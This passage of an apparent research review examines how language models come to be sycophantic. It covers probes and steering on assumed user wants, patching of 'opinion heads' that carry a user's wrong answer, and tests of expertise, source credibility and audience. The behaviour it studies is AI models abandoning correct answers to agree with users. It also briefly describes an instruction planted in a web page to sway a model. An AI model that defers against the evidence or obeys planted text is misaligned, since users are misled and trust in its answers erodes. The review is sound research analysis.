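*Verbalizing LLMs' Assumptions to Reduce Sycophancy*, a workshop abstract on the same method, claims that intervening on the representations can reduce sycophancy without harming task performance. The steering results support this more modest claim.

### The missing run

The experiments below provide evidence about two arrows in the causal diagram, one from the cue to the user model and the other from the user model to the answer.

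| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions and ratings | the prompt, to ask for assumptions | assumptions and replies | an association between user model and answer |
| Added sentences | the prompt, to name an assumption | probe readings | cue to user model |
| Steering along assumptions | activations | ratings of replies | user model to answer |
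| Steering along sycophancy | activations | ratings and quality of replies | side effects of steering |

The evidence for the two arrows comes from separate experiments with different interventions. For the first arrow, Cheng and colleagues relied on artificial sentences, but they did not use the sentences' effect on the replies in this test. For the second, they steered the model at strengths they chose without reference to those sentences or to any natural cue. As with the story and the anxiety in the immigration experiment, simply combining two average effects does not give an indirect effect.

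The probes could at least have put the two interventions on the same scale. Adding αv to every activation that a probe averages changes its reading by

vᵀ(h̄ + αv) − vᵀh̄ = α‖v‖².

To imitate a cue that raises the reading from ŷ₀ to ŷ₁, an experimenter would therefore choose

α* = (ŷ₁ − ŷ₀)/‖v‖².

In a hypothetical example, a plea for reassurance raises the reading from 0.4 to 0.7, and ‖v‖² is 0.2. Then α* is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and steering at −4 lowers the reading by 0.8, more than two and a half times the 0.3 that the plea added. Steering at −4 might therefore make replies much less validating even if removing only the plea's contribution would barely change them.

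Some of the steering does come close to the run that mediation requires. Many of the Reddit posts and advice requests already contain natural cues, and steering with a negative α weakens the assumption while leaving those cues in place. But the experiment has no measure of M(0), the assumption's value without the cue, to steer back to. For a post from someone who left rubbish in a park, M(0) would have to come from a version that told the same story without inviting reassurance. Without that second prompt, the study cannot estimate Y(1, M(0)) or the share of the cue's effect that the assumption mediates, which could be most of it or almost none.

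For a survey of people's expectations, Cheng and colleagues wrote 48 pairs of statements on topics such as social dilemmas and health worries. In each pair, one statement implicitly seeks validation and the other seeks objective information. They could have begun a causal test by recording the model's activations on the information-seeking statement and patching them into a run on the validation-seeking one, although the statements in a pair may also differ in tone and length.

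They also acknowledge that steering does not establish "a unique internal assumption state", because there may be "an unidentified latent causal mediator" or the directions may capture correlated features of the language. For instance, a network might represent only that a conversation is delicate. Delicate conversations often involve people who want validation, so a probe for validation-seeking would detect that representation, and steering along it would make replies gentler. The results would then appear to support the reassurance explanation even though the network had never estimated what its user wanted.

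In an appendix, the researchers tested whether steering along a direction changes the assumption that the model states, as it should if the direction represents that assumption. The stated assumption shifted significantly in the expected direction for 17 of the 27 probes on Llama-70B, but for only 15 of the 36 on Llama-8B. (The appendix describes the expected relation with α as negative, whereas the steering equation implies a positive one. This may be a slip or a change of sign convention.) Nearly all the probes could change how validating the replies were, so at least some must have done so without detectably changing the stated assumption. Models, particularly small ones, may report their assumptions unreliably. If not, these directions affected the replies through something other than the assumptions they were meant to represent.

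### What people expect from a machine

Cheng and colleagues propose that models assume people want validation because they learned from people talking to each other. Someone who asks a friend "does my outfit look OK?" may well want reassurance, but the same person might ask a chatbot to get an honest opinion. A model trained on human conversation would interpret the question as the friend would.

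They tested the first half of this idea by asking people what kind of support they associated with a question. One group imagined asking an AI system the question, and the other judged what a person asking it was seeking. Both groups chose among information, esteem support (such as reassurance), and emotional support (such as comfort).

| Questions | Esteem or emotional support, asking a person | Esteem or emotional support, asking an AI |
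|---|---|---|
| 48 written to seek validation implicitly | 94% | 58% |
| 50 Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

On the same material, the models' average scores for validation-seeking were above 0.72. These scores can't be compared directly with percentages of people, so the researchers also counted how often a model's sycophancy-raising assumptions outscored the others. This happened more often than people in the AI condition chose esteem or emotional support.

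However, the two groups answered different questions. One reported what they would expect from an AI, and the other reported what the asker was seeking. Someone might want comfort without expecting a machine to provide it. In that case, the gap would reflect a low opinion of chatbots' ability to comfort, and a model that assumed its user wanted comfort would be right. A second survey avoids most of this problem. For 90 texts, annotators scored what the author wanted. The researchers described the texts either as messages or as messages to an AI. Annotators who were told the author was writing to an AI gave higher scores for information and practical help. This supports the idea that people want different things from machines, but the paper does not report a matching fall in the wish for validation.

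Even in the first survey, more than half of the answers about AI were for esteem or emotional support. On these questions, a model that assumes its user wants reassurance would be right more often than wrong. If it makes that assumption too often, the fix would be to distinguish better between users rather than to make the assumption less likely for everyone. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn against shifting a model uniformly towards one assumption.

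There is less evidence for the second half of the proposal, that training on human conversation produced the models' assumptions. The surveys show that these assumptions resemble what people expect of each other, but a preference for comforting replies during later training could have produced the same resemblance. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to change the text about people in a model's training data and observe what the model then assumes.

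### Changing assumptions by training

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed that, although they focused more on users' motives than on reassurance. They trained four versions of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about how people use chatbots. Each version's documents covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just getting a task done.

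This changed what the models inferred about individual users. The antisocial model, which was given text about exploitation, inferred bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests. No other version did so for more than 2%.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the models 300 requests for advice, using Cheng and colleagues' prompts to elicit assumptions and the same three scales to rate the replies. The antisocial model scored users at 0.32 for objectivity-seeking, compared with 0.60 for the original model. It had the lowest ratings of any version on all three scales, between 2.5 and 3.6, although Cheng and colleagues' initial prediction implied that it would be more sycophantic. A second open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, also had its lowest ratings on validation and framing after antisocial training.

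The low rating for indirectness agrees with the surprising steering result, in which weakening the assumption that users seek objectivity made replies more direct. The low ratings for validation and framing need another explanation, which may lie in how the models described users. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a cheaper car repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the relationship, while the antisocial model described someone using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Words related to manipulation, coercion and the like appeared in 36% of the antisocial model's descriptions, and in 8% or fewer of those from the original model and the other three versions.

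In the original model, the stated assumption that the user wanted validation had a correlation of 0.31 with how validating the reply was. In the antisocial model, that correlation was −0.02, although the belief that the user was right still predicted validation, with a correlation of 0.35. A model can evidently assume that someone wants validation and not provide it, perhaps because it also assumes the person does not deserve it.

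Kumar and colleagues also trained two control models, one on accounts of good luck and one on accounts of bad luck, to check whether emotional content alone could explain the results. The good-luck model described users as seeking validation or reassurance in 7% of cases, compared with 27% for the original model, yet its replies were at least as sycophantic. Taken alone, this result would count against the reassurance explanation, but the model's scores on the structured questions had not changed, so the two measures conflict on whether its assumption that users want reassurance had weakened at all.

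Training changes a mediator much less precisely than patching or steering does, because it alters weights throughout the network. The antisocial model differed from the original in far more than its view of users. It chose Machiavellian answers on a personality test 96% of the time, up from 22%, and its average alignment rating on a set of open-ended questions fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. A colder model might flatter people less whatever it assumed about them. In the notation of mediation analysis, training changes the function Y(t, m) as well as the value of m, so a comparison with the original model gives neither the natural nor the pure indirect effect. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule out changes of persona and emotion by intervening on the corresponding directions, but they checked the effect on beliefs about users and on decisions in a money game, not on sycophancy.

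Kumar and colleagues write that Cheng and colleagues showed that assumptions drive sycophancy, but their own results suggest that how much an assumption matters also depends on the model's attitude to its users. Further training can change that attitude, so researchers who measured the share of sycophancy that validation-seeking mediates in one version of a chatbot would have to measure it again in the next.

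## Stated wrong answers: the attention heads that carry them

Cheng and colleagues never ran a prompt that contained a cue while holding the model's assumptions at the values they have without the cue. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (2026), by Chen, Ying and colleagues, a different group from the one that built the dashboard, reports experiments of this kind on factual sycophancy. Factual sycophancy suits the method because the cue can be one sentence and the answer one letter. The study covers the open models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

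### Three prompts

The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions, mostly in science and medicine. The plain prompt asks the question, and the deceptive prompt adds the user's mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Both end with the opening of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter it chooses. If the right answer is D, a sycophantic model answers D to the plain prompt and B to the deceptive one.

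Only one of these runs contains an opinion, and the model is about to write a different letter in each. So if patching a component restores the answer D, that component may process the opinion, or it may just fetch whichever letter the model is going to write.

A third prompt distinguishes between these possibilities. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion and swaps the letters attached to helium and hydrogen, leaving their text in place. The model now correctly answers B. A component that only retrieves answers should matter in both comparisons, while one that processes the opinion should matter only in the comparison with the deceptive prompt.

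### What the score measures

Let Δ be the model's logit (its raw score for a token) for the letter it chose on the plain prompt, minus its logit for the letter it chose on the other prompt. The researchers ran the deceptive prompt, replaced one activation with its value from the plain run, and calculated the normalised logit difference:

(Δ_patched − Δ_deceptive) / (Δ_plain − Δ_deceptive).

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference. The patched run is Y(1, M(0)), so the numerator is the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denominator is the total effect, both with their signs reversed. The score is therefore the NIE as a share of the total effect. The formula for the label-swapped prompt is the same, except that the label-swapped run replaces the deceptive one.

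In these comparisons, Chen and colleagues patched only from the plain run into the other run, so they did not estimate the pure indirect effect (PIE) or the interaction. A related experiment suggests that this omission could matter. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models short passages arguing for a wrong option, along with copies that replaced the option's name with a phrase such as "a person". They patched the outputs of eight attention heads from each version into the other. In Llama 3 8B, the patch corresponding to the PIE changed the probability of the correct answer by 60 percentage points, and the one corresponding to the NIE changed it by 38. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 12 and 60. Whether the chosen heads matter more in Llama or in Gemma therefore depends on which effect is measured.

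### Opinion first, answer later

To find the layer at which Llama's answer emerges, Chen and colleagues first used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The probability of each of the four answer letters stayed near 25% until layer 16. After that, the correct letter's probability rose in the plain run, while the user's letter rose in the deceptive run.

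They then patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. With the label-swapped prompt, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. With the deceptive prompt, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Information that depends on the opinion and influences the answer therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the model retrieves any answer. The logit lens did not show this information because it was not yet in a form that favoured a particular letter.

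Any cue would give scores near 1 in the final layers, so the gap between the two curves is more informative.

Patching individual heads showed a similar division. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in one comparison strongly predicted its effect in the other (r = 0.85), as expected of heads that retrieve answers in general. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which the researchers call opinion heads, had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Probes could decode the user's wrong answer from these heads' outputs in the deceptive run, but decoded the correct answer poorly in both runs.

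The other two models have the same two stages, but the opinion's effect is spread over more heads.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of answer retrieval | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Opinion heads patched together | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Sycophantic answers left after that patch | 13.5% | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Largest gain in accuracy on deceptive prompts from disabling one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
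| Largest loss in accuracy on plain prompts from disabling one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

The last two rows come from ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. Chen and colleagues point out that this removes everything the head does, while patching removes only what differs between the two prompts. Zero may also be a value the head never produces on a real prompt. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which the first sentence makes the model more likely to complete the second with "Tokyo". On average, zeroing 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's preference 1.46 times as much as the distracting sentence had. Ablation can show that disabling some heads is a useful way to reduce sycophancy, but it does not measure how much of the opinion's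 effect passes through them.

### Other ways of disagreeing

To check whether the opinion heads respond only to option letters, the researchers used TriviaQA, whose questions models answer in their own words. They took a plausible wrong answer from the model's own alternatives and presented it as the user's opinion. Eight of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same as before. Eight of the ten also matched when the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had given the right one.

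In a third test, the user described an answer without using any of its words. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user said they believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Again, eight of the top ten heads were the same.

When the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user stated a specific opinion. Some of the others had a negative effect when the user named an answer and a positive one when the user only expressed doubt. Probes could decode the model's original, correct answer from several of them, so Chen and colleagues suggested that these heads suppress it.

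Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had already found heads involved in this behaviour in two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. These heads attended especially to the user's expression of doubt. Steering them reduced the share of correct answers that Llama 3.2 abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3, where the share fell from 40.7% to 34.4%.

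The evidence about doubt is weaker than the evidence about stated opinions. Mistral showed a similar separation, but Gemma-2-9B gave way on only 0.8% of the questions, leaving 12 examples, too few to analyse. The comparison is also less controlled, because the uncued activations come from the first turn, before the model has answered, while the cued run contains both the model's answer and the user's doubt. Some of the heads may therefore respond to the presence of an earlier answer. A second turn with a neutral remark, such as "Please give your answer again", would be a better baseline.

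### Only the questions that flipped

The study has two clear strengths as a test of mediation. It patches in values the network produced on a matched prompt, and it uses a label-swapped prompt to identify which heads would matter for any change of answer. Its main limitation is the choice of questions.

The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, followed the correct answer when they swapped letters or option texts, and switched to a wrong answer when the user stated it. The last condition selects on the outcome. Of the questions that passed the other checks, Llama switched on 32.8% for at least one of the three wrong options. The researchers then used the wrong option that influenced the model most. An opinion chosen at random from the three would have changed the model's answer on between 11% and 33% of these questions.

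The experimenter observes both the patched and unpatched outcomes for each question, so selecting on the outcome does not create a false association between the mediator and the outcome, as it can in a study of people. But the average describes only questions on which the model gave way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opinion shifts Δ by 6 on a third of the questions, which all flip, and that 4 of the 6 passes through the opinion heads. On the other questions, which do not flip, it shifts Δ by 2, of which 0.5 passes through the heads. The heads then mediate 67% of the effect among the flipped questions but 50% among all of them. The real difference could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

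Selection also makes the percentages in the table hard to interpret. Every selected question starts with a sycophantic answer, so the sycophancy rate begins at 100% and patching can only lower it. A small change may be enough to restore the correct answer if the model only slightly favored the user's. For example, if an opinion lowers Δ from 3 to −0.5, undoing a fifth of that change raises Δ to 0.2, which makes the answer correct again. Reducing sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% therefore does not mean that the four heads mediate 86.5% of the effect.

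The excluded questions, on which the model didn't adopt the user's answer, could also have tested whether the opinion heads carry that answer. In every deceptive run the researchers analysed, the user's answer was also the one the model was about to give. If the heads carry the user's answer, probes should be able to decode it even when the model gives a different one.

Other studies select their examples similarly. Sun and colleagues kept 277 of 1,179 prompt pairs for Llama 3, requiring that the model switch to the wrong answer and clearly prefer it. Zheng and Shi required the distracting sentence to lower the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5. One reason for such filters is that a score divided by the total effect becomes unstable when that effect is close to zero. Researchers could instead include every question the model knows, average the NIE and the total effect separately, and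 divide one average by the other.

### A belief or a named answer?

The NIE shows that information passing through the opinion heads affects the answer, but it doesn't show what that information represents. It could represent a belief attributed to the user ("this person thinks it is B"), or it could just identify an answer put forward in the prompt ("B"), which would require no user model.

None of Llama's ten main opinion heads met the study's two criteria for induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. Such heads could have produced the answer "B" by simple copying, because the deceptive prompt ends with the same words that the user wrote before "B". Copying also could not explain the result with the description of hydrogen.

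Chen and colleagues also moved head outputs between unrelated TriviaQA questions. Outputs from the retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer more likely on the second question, and outputs from the opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. The researchers infer that an opinion head mostly carries a reference, something like "the answer the user gave", which later layers resolve using the rest of the prompt. But a reference to "the answer just proposed", regardless of who proposed it, would produce the same results.

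A prompt can affect an answer even if it attributes no belief to anyone. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any word that has appeared earlier in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Unlike the behaviour of induction heads, it does not depend on a repeated phrase, so ruling out induction heads does not rule it out.

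False statements have a similar effect. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) placed statements such as "Tokyo is part of France" before questions such as which country Tokyo is in. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.2% to 55.3%. The prompts did not attribute the statements to anyone, although a model might still treat them as the user's claims.

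Chen and colleagues' own results give some support to the simpler explanation. They repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama, which had no chatbot training, and replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten main early heads were the same as in the chatbot version with the same wording. The chatbot's ten main early heads had more than twice the effect in the chatbot that they had in the base model, while the retrieval heads had hardly changed. Chat training thus seems to amplify an existing response to asserted answers. It may also have taught the model to treat those assertions as the user's beliefs, but this comparison cannot show that.

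Some of the same heads can also matter when the influence comes from a source other than the user. Sun and colleagues compared a user's argument for a wrong answer with an instruction planted in a web page telling the model to choose that page. In Llama 3, seven of the ten most influential heads were the same in both cases. Four of the seven are in layer 17 or later, where we would expect heads that retrieve answers, but the other three are in layers 14 and 15. It is unknown whether these three are also opinion heads in Chen and colleagues' sense.

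Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed the wrong answer to a third person, such as a doctor. That answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers at which Chen and colleagues place the start of answer retrieval. The effect grew with the person's medical expertise. Merely mentioning the wrong answer would not explain that increase, but the expertise was a third person's, not the user's.

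The choice of comparison affects which heads an experiment finds. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that many of the heads that matter for sycophancy also matter for lying. Chen and colleagues attribute this overlap to the study's comparison of correct and incorrect opinions, which would tend to pick out heads that respond to truth. They instead compare an opinion with no opinion, which adds both a belief and an extra mention of an answer.

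A better control would keep the mentioned answers the same and change only who believes them:

- "I believe the answer is (B). My brother believes the answer is (C)."
- "I believe the answer is (C). My brother believes the answer is (B)."

The experimenter would run the model on the first prompt, but replace the opinion heads' outputs with those from the second. If the heads carry the user's belief, the model's preference should move from B towards C. If they carry only which answers the prompt named, little should change. Half of the prompts should mention the brother first, because a head might favour the first or last answer mentioned.

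Single-opinion prompts would help identify what else the heads respond to. The experimenter could compare "I believe the answer is (B)" with "My brother believes the answer is (B), but I have no idea" and with "I haven't read option (B) yet". Patching between these prompts in both directions would show whether the heads' outputs are interchangeable. If the brother's opinion has the same effect as the user's, the heads probably carry whichever answer someone endorses. If the unread option also has that effect, mentioning an option is enough to produce it.

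Even if the heads carry the user's belief, they might not carry inferred intent. A user who writes "I believe the answer is (B)" states a belief but doesn't say whether they want the model to agree. A model could give that belief too much weight as evidence, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue, without estimating what the user wants.

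## Expertise, source and audience: does the user matter?

A model that repeats a user's wrong answer may be treating that answer as evidence or trying to please the user. Researchers can compare these explanations without looking inside the network by keeping the false claim the same and changing what the prompt says about the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the user's expertise. Shapira and colleagues varied who made the claim and who would see the model's answer.

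Such tests rely on the definition of the natural indirect effect (NIE), the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). If the cue never changes the mediator, the two terms are identical and the NIE is zero. The NIE is also zero if the cue changes the mediator but the answer to the cued prompt is the same whatever value the mediator takes. Either finding would rule out a mediator without any patching.

Experiments usually measure average effects, which can be zero when effects on individual questions cancel out. For example, inferring that the user is an expert might make a model defer on some questions and reason more carefully on others. A null result is also weak evidence against mediation unless the experiment changed the supposed mediator.

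### Beginners and experts

Wang and colleagues tested seven open models of similar size on the MMLU exam questions. Before each question they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a randomly chosen wrong option. On average, the models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The effect of the opinion is smaller than 63.7 percentage points, because these figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random would match the user on a quarter of all questions.

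The researchers then added GPT-4o-generated descriptions of the user at three levels of expertise. A beginner might be "a Novice in High-school Statistics" and an advanced user "an Expert in Abstract Algebra". They report that expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points within any model. Their full results show larger differences for Qwen2.5 (4.5 points) and Pythia (7.2), but no consistent direction. Averaged over the seven models, agreement was 62.8% with beginners and 62.3% with advanced users.

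They also attributed the opinions to someone else, using the same descriptions in the third person. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer that the prompt suggested.

| Model | User is a beginner | User is advanced | Third person is a beginner | Third person is advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
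| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

Every model agreed more with an opinion when the user held it than when a third person of the same expertise did.

The last two columns are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that models ignore expertise. In the four instruction-tuned models (the first four in the table), a third person's expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points. These models must have distinguished novices from experts, at least when the person described was not the user.

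### Do overlapping representations show that expertise is missing?

Wang and colleagues explain the null result for users by saying that models "do not encode" user authority internally. As evidence, they plotted activations from layer 32 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen2.5 using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Prompts with only an opinion formed one cluster, while prompts from beginners, intermediate users and advanced users overlapped in another.

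They also compared the centres of the groups using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. In Llama, the similarity was 0.997 between intermediate and advanced users, 0.934 between beginners and intermediate users, and 0.903 between beginners and advanced users. Beginners and advanced users were the least similar, as we would expect if the model represented expertise.

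Two groups can also be perfectly separable when the cosine similarity between their centres is high. Suppose the centres are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because both have the same large first coordinate. But if the second coordinate varies by only 0.1 within each group, a linear probe could separate them every time. In Wang and colleagues' data, the shared coordinate could reflect the extra descriptive sentence, which every expertise prompt has and the opinion-only prompts lack.

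PCA has a similar weakness, since a network can use information that accounts for little of the variation in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to perfectly compute a simple feature and a complicated one. The simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the complicated one only about 5%. A PCA plot showed clear clusters for the simple feature but no clear pattern for the complicated one, although the network needed both.

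The evidence is weaker still because it comes from layer 32, the last layer of this version of Llama. Wang and colleagues' own logit-lens analysis shows the model's preference shifting towards the user's answer between about layers 16 and 19, so the model could have used an estimate of expertise earlier and not retained it at layer 32. Patching activations at layer 32 did change how often Llama agreed with the user, but replacing an activation just before the output would transfer the effect of almost any cue.

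Other studies suggest that models can represent expertise. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an expertise direction from first-person statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." Activations lay further along this direction when users said they worked in a profession relevant to their question. Steering Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B towards expertise made their answers harder to read. Fuentes and Mueller call this mediation, but their experiment, like the other steering studies, shows that the direction can control answers and does not measure an indirect effect.

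Training a probe on Wang and colleagues' prompts would not settle the question either, because the probe could succeed just by detecting the words "novice" and "expert". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds a similar problem in the dashboard study's conversations with simulated users, where a classifier using only short sequences of words and letters beat all the probes that the dashboard used for steering. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot establish that the language model has a user model, though this result doesn't show that it lacks one.

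The null result could mean that claimed expertise did not change the model's estimate of the user, that the estimate did not affect the answer, or that its effects cancelled each other out. The evidence from PCA and cosine similarity does not distinguish between these explanations.

### When credentials do matter

Joswin and colleagues found that models defer more to a doctor's wrong answer than to a medical student's. They suggest three reasons why Wang and colleagues found so little effect of user expertise. General descriptions of competence may influence models less than recognised titles do. The descriptions may not have matched the questions; for example, a junior in machine learning might give an opinion about high-school biology. Models may also discount credentials that users claim for themselves.

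The first two reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kinds of description raised agreement in four models when they applied to a third person. There is also some evidence against the third reason. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open models in which users claimed medical roles for themselves. Models that had answered correctly gave in to a false objection 9.0% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% if the user was a layperson. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians.

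This difference may partly come from how the users presented the claim. The physician's objection began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", while the layperson's referred to something read online. Deference also did not simply increase with the user's medical training, since models gave in to medical students more often than to nurses. Still, a user's claimed credentials can evidently matter, and Wang and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for every model, role and subject.

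Joswin and colleagues' results also show that a high cosine similarity implies little about behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, the average changes in activation caused by a physician's hint and by a first-year student's had a cosine similarity of 0.85, yet the physician's hint lowered accuracy far more. Adding the average difference between the two hints' effects to the model's activations had almost no effect on accuracy, but adding the difference measured on the question being tested lowered it. Comparing group averages, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore miss the part of a representation that affects the answer. However, the differences come from the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, so they may represent the hinted answer more than the authority of its source.

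Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in practice. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had another AI assistant disagree with a model and varied whether the prompt called that assistant a specialist. The label made Claude Sonnet 4 change its answer 2.6 percentage points more often overall but 2.5 points less often without the legal questions, so the overall average hid opposite effects in different subjects. In a stricter test, where the specialist and the unlabelled assistant gave identical arguments, the label made four newer models change their answers 2.0 points more often on average.

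### The user as one source among many

Shapira and colleagues studied four frontier models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then added a claim to each question that a wrong option was correct, and chose that option by asking another model which mistake was most plausible. The claim came from the user, an unnamed acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

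Models followed a claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance, but credible sources had much more influence than either. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. When the user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models were nearly as likely to adopt it as when they received it from the tool directly.

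Bayes' rule shows why some of this deference may be sensible. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives a probability of 90% to option A and 5% to option B. A source that is right with probability r says B. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine options, then

odds of B against A = (5/90) × r / ((1 − r)/9).

For a source that is right 90% of the time, the odds become 4.5 to 1 and the model should switch to B. At 50% they are 1 to 2, and at 20% they are 1 to 8, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. Shapira and colleagues define factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves, which here would mean acting as if r were higher than it is. They do not assume that models calculate odds like these.

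A model that treats claims as evidence should also change its answer more readily when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question many times to see how consistently they answered, then suggested a different option. On economics questions, models switched 10.1% of the time when their earlier answers were all the same and 37.6% of the time when those answers varied. Guo and colleagues attribute switches from consistent answers to sycophancy, but a model could also switch because it gives the suggestion too much weight as evidence.

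Ping and colleagues' results fit less well. In their experiment, invented sources made models more likely to accept a false claim in a user's first message, but less likely to accept it as an objection to an answer they had already given. The acceptance rate for objections fell from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several. In their written reasoning, the models examined the sources more closely when they came as an objection, which may explain the drop.

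How much of this deference counts as sycophancy depends on the definition. *BASIL* (2025) measures only the extra shift in belief when an opinion comes from the user instead of another agent. By that standard, much of what Shapira and colleagues observed would not be sycophancy, because other sources produce it too. *Pander Score* (2026) counts any support for the user's apparent position beyond what new evidence justifies. A model that trusted everyone too much would be sycophantic by this definition but not by *BASIL*'s.

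### When the user and a source disagree

Most of the external sources reach the model through the user. A person who writes "A professor says the answer is B" probably leans towards B, so a model that adjusts its answers to please the user would also choose B. The lookup tool avoids this problem because its result goes directly to the model.

Shapira and colleagues also had the user and a source support different wrong answers in the same prompt, for example "A university professor says the answer is C. I believe the answer is B." They swapped the two answers and the order of the statements to balance any preference for a particular option or for the last one mentioned. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) found such an order effect, with models agreeing with users more when the user's opinion came last. When models in Shapira and colleagues' tests changed their answer, they sided with the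 more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

This is strong evidence that agreeing with the user does not take priority over everything else. A tendency to agree could still have some influence, which a strong source outweighs. A fairer test would set the user against an equally credible source. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) comes closer by setting people's answers against another language model's. Models that changed their answers tended to switch to the human experts' answer, but when the prompt called the people friends, they tended to switch to the other model's.

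### When the user cannot see the answer

A person who flatters to win approval has less reason to do so when the person being flattered won't know. Shapira and colleagues therefore told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, the user's false claim shifted answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount.

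Models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and whether the user could respond. In a second task, models chose between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number of points whoever received it. For some payoffs, the better choice depended on the audience, which let the researchers check that models could act on this information.

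However, the instructions in both conditions stated that only factual correctness would affect the score. If a model agrees with users because it expects approval to count toward its score, these instructions may have removed that reason to agree, including when the user could see the answer. The two conditions would then give the same result even if approval matters in ordinary conversations.

This objection weakens the comparison between the two audiences, but not the finding that the false claim still changed answers even with instructions that approval was irrelevant. If the instructions removed the motive to seek approval, something else must have caused the remaining deference.

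Measuring how much the instructions reduced deference would require a third condition that did not mention scoring. Suppose a false claim raised the rate of wrong answers by 40 percentage points in an ordinary prompt and by 25 in both audience conditions. Then at least 25 of the 40 points would not depend on calculating what would win approval. The other 15 might, or the instructions might have led to more careful answers by stating that correctness counted.

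Training may also have rewarded agreement so often that the model now agrees out of habit, without representing who is watching or what they want. The audience experiment cannot rule this out, but such a habit would be a direct reaction to the cue, not an effect of inferred intent.

### Less sycophancy, less learning

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers, models that resist users should also resist better-informed sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a set of questions, half of which the model had initially answered incorrectly. In those cases, the user or source supported the correct answer, so accepting the claim would correct the model's answer.

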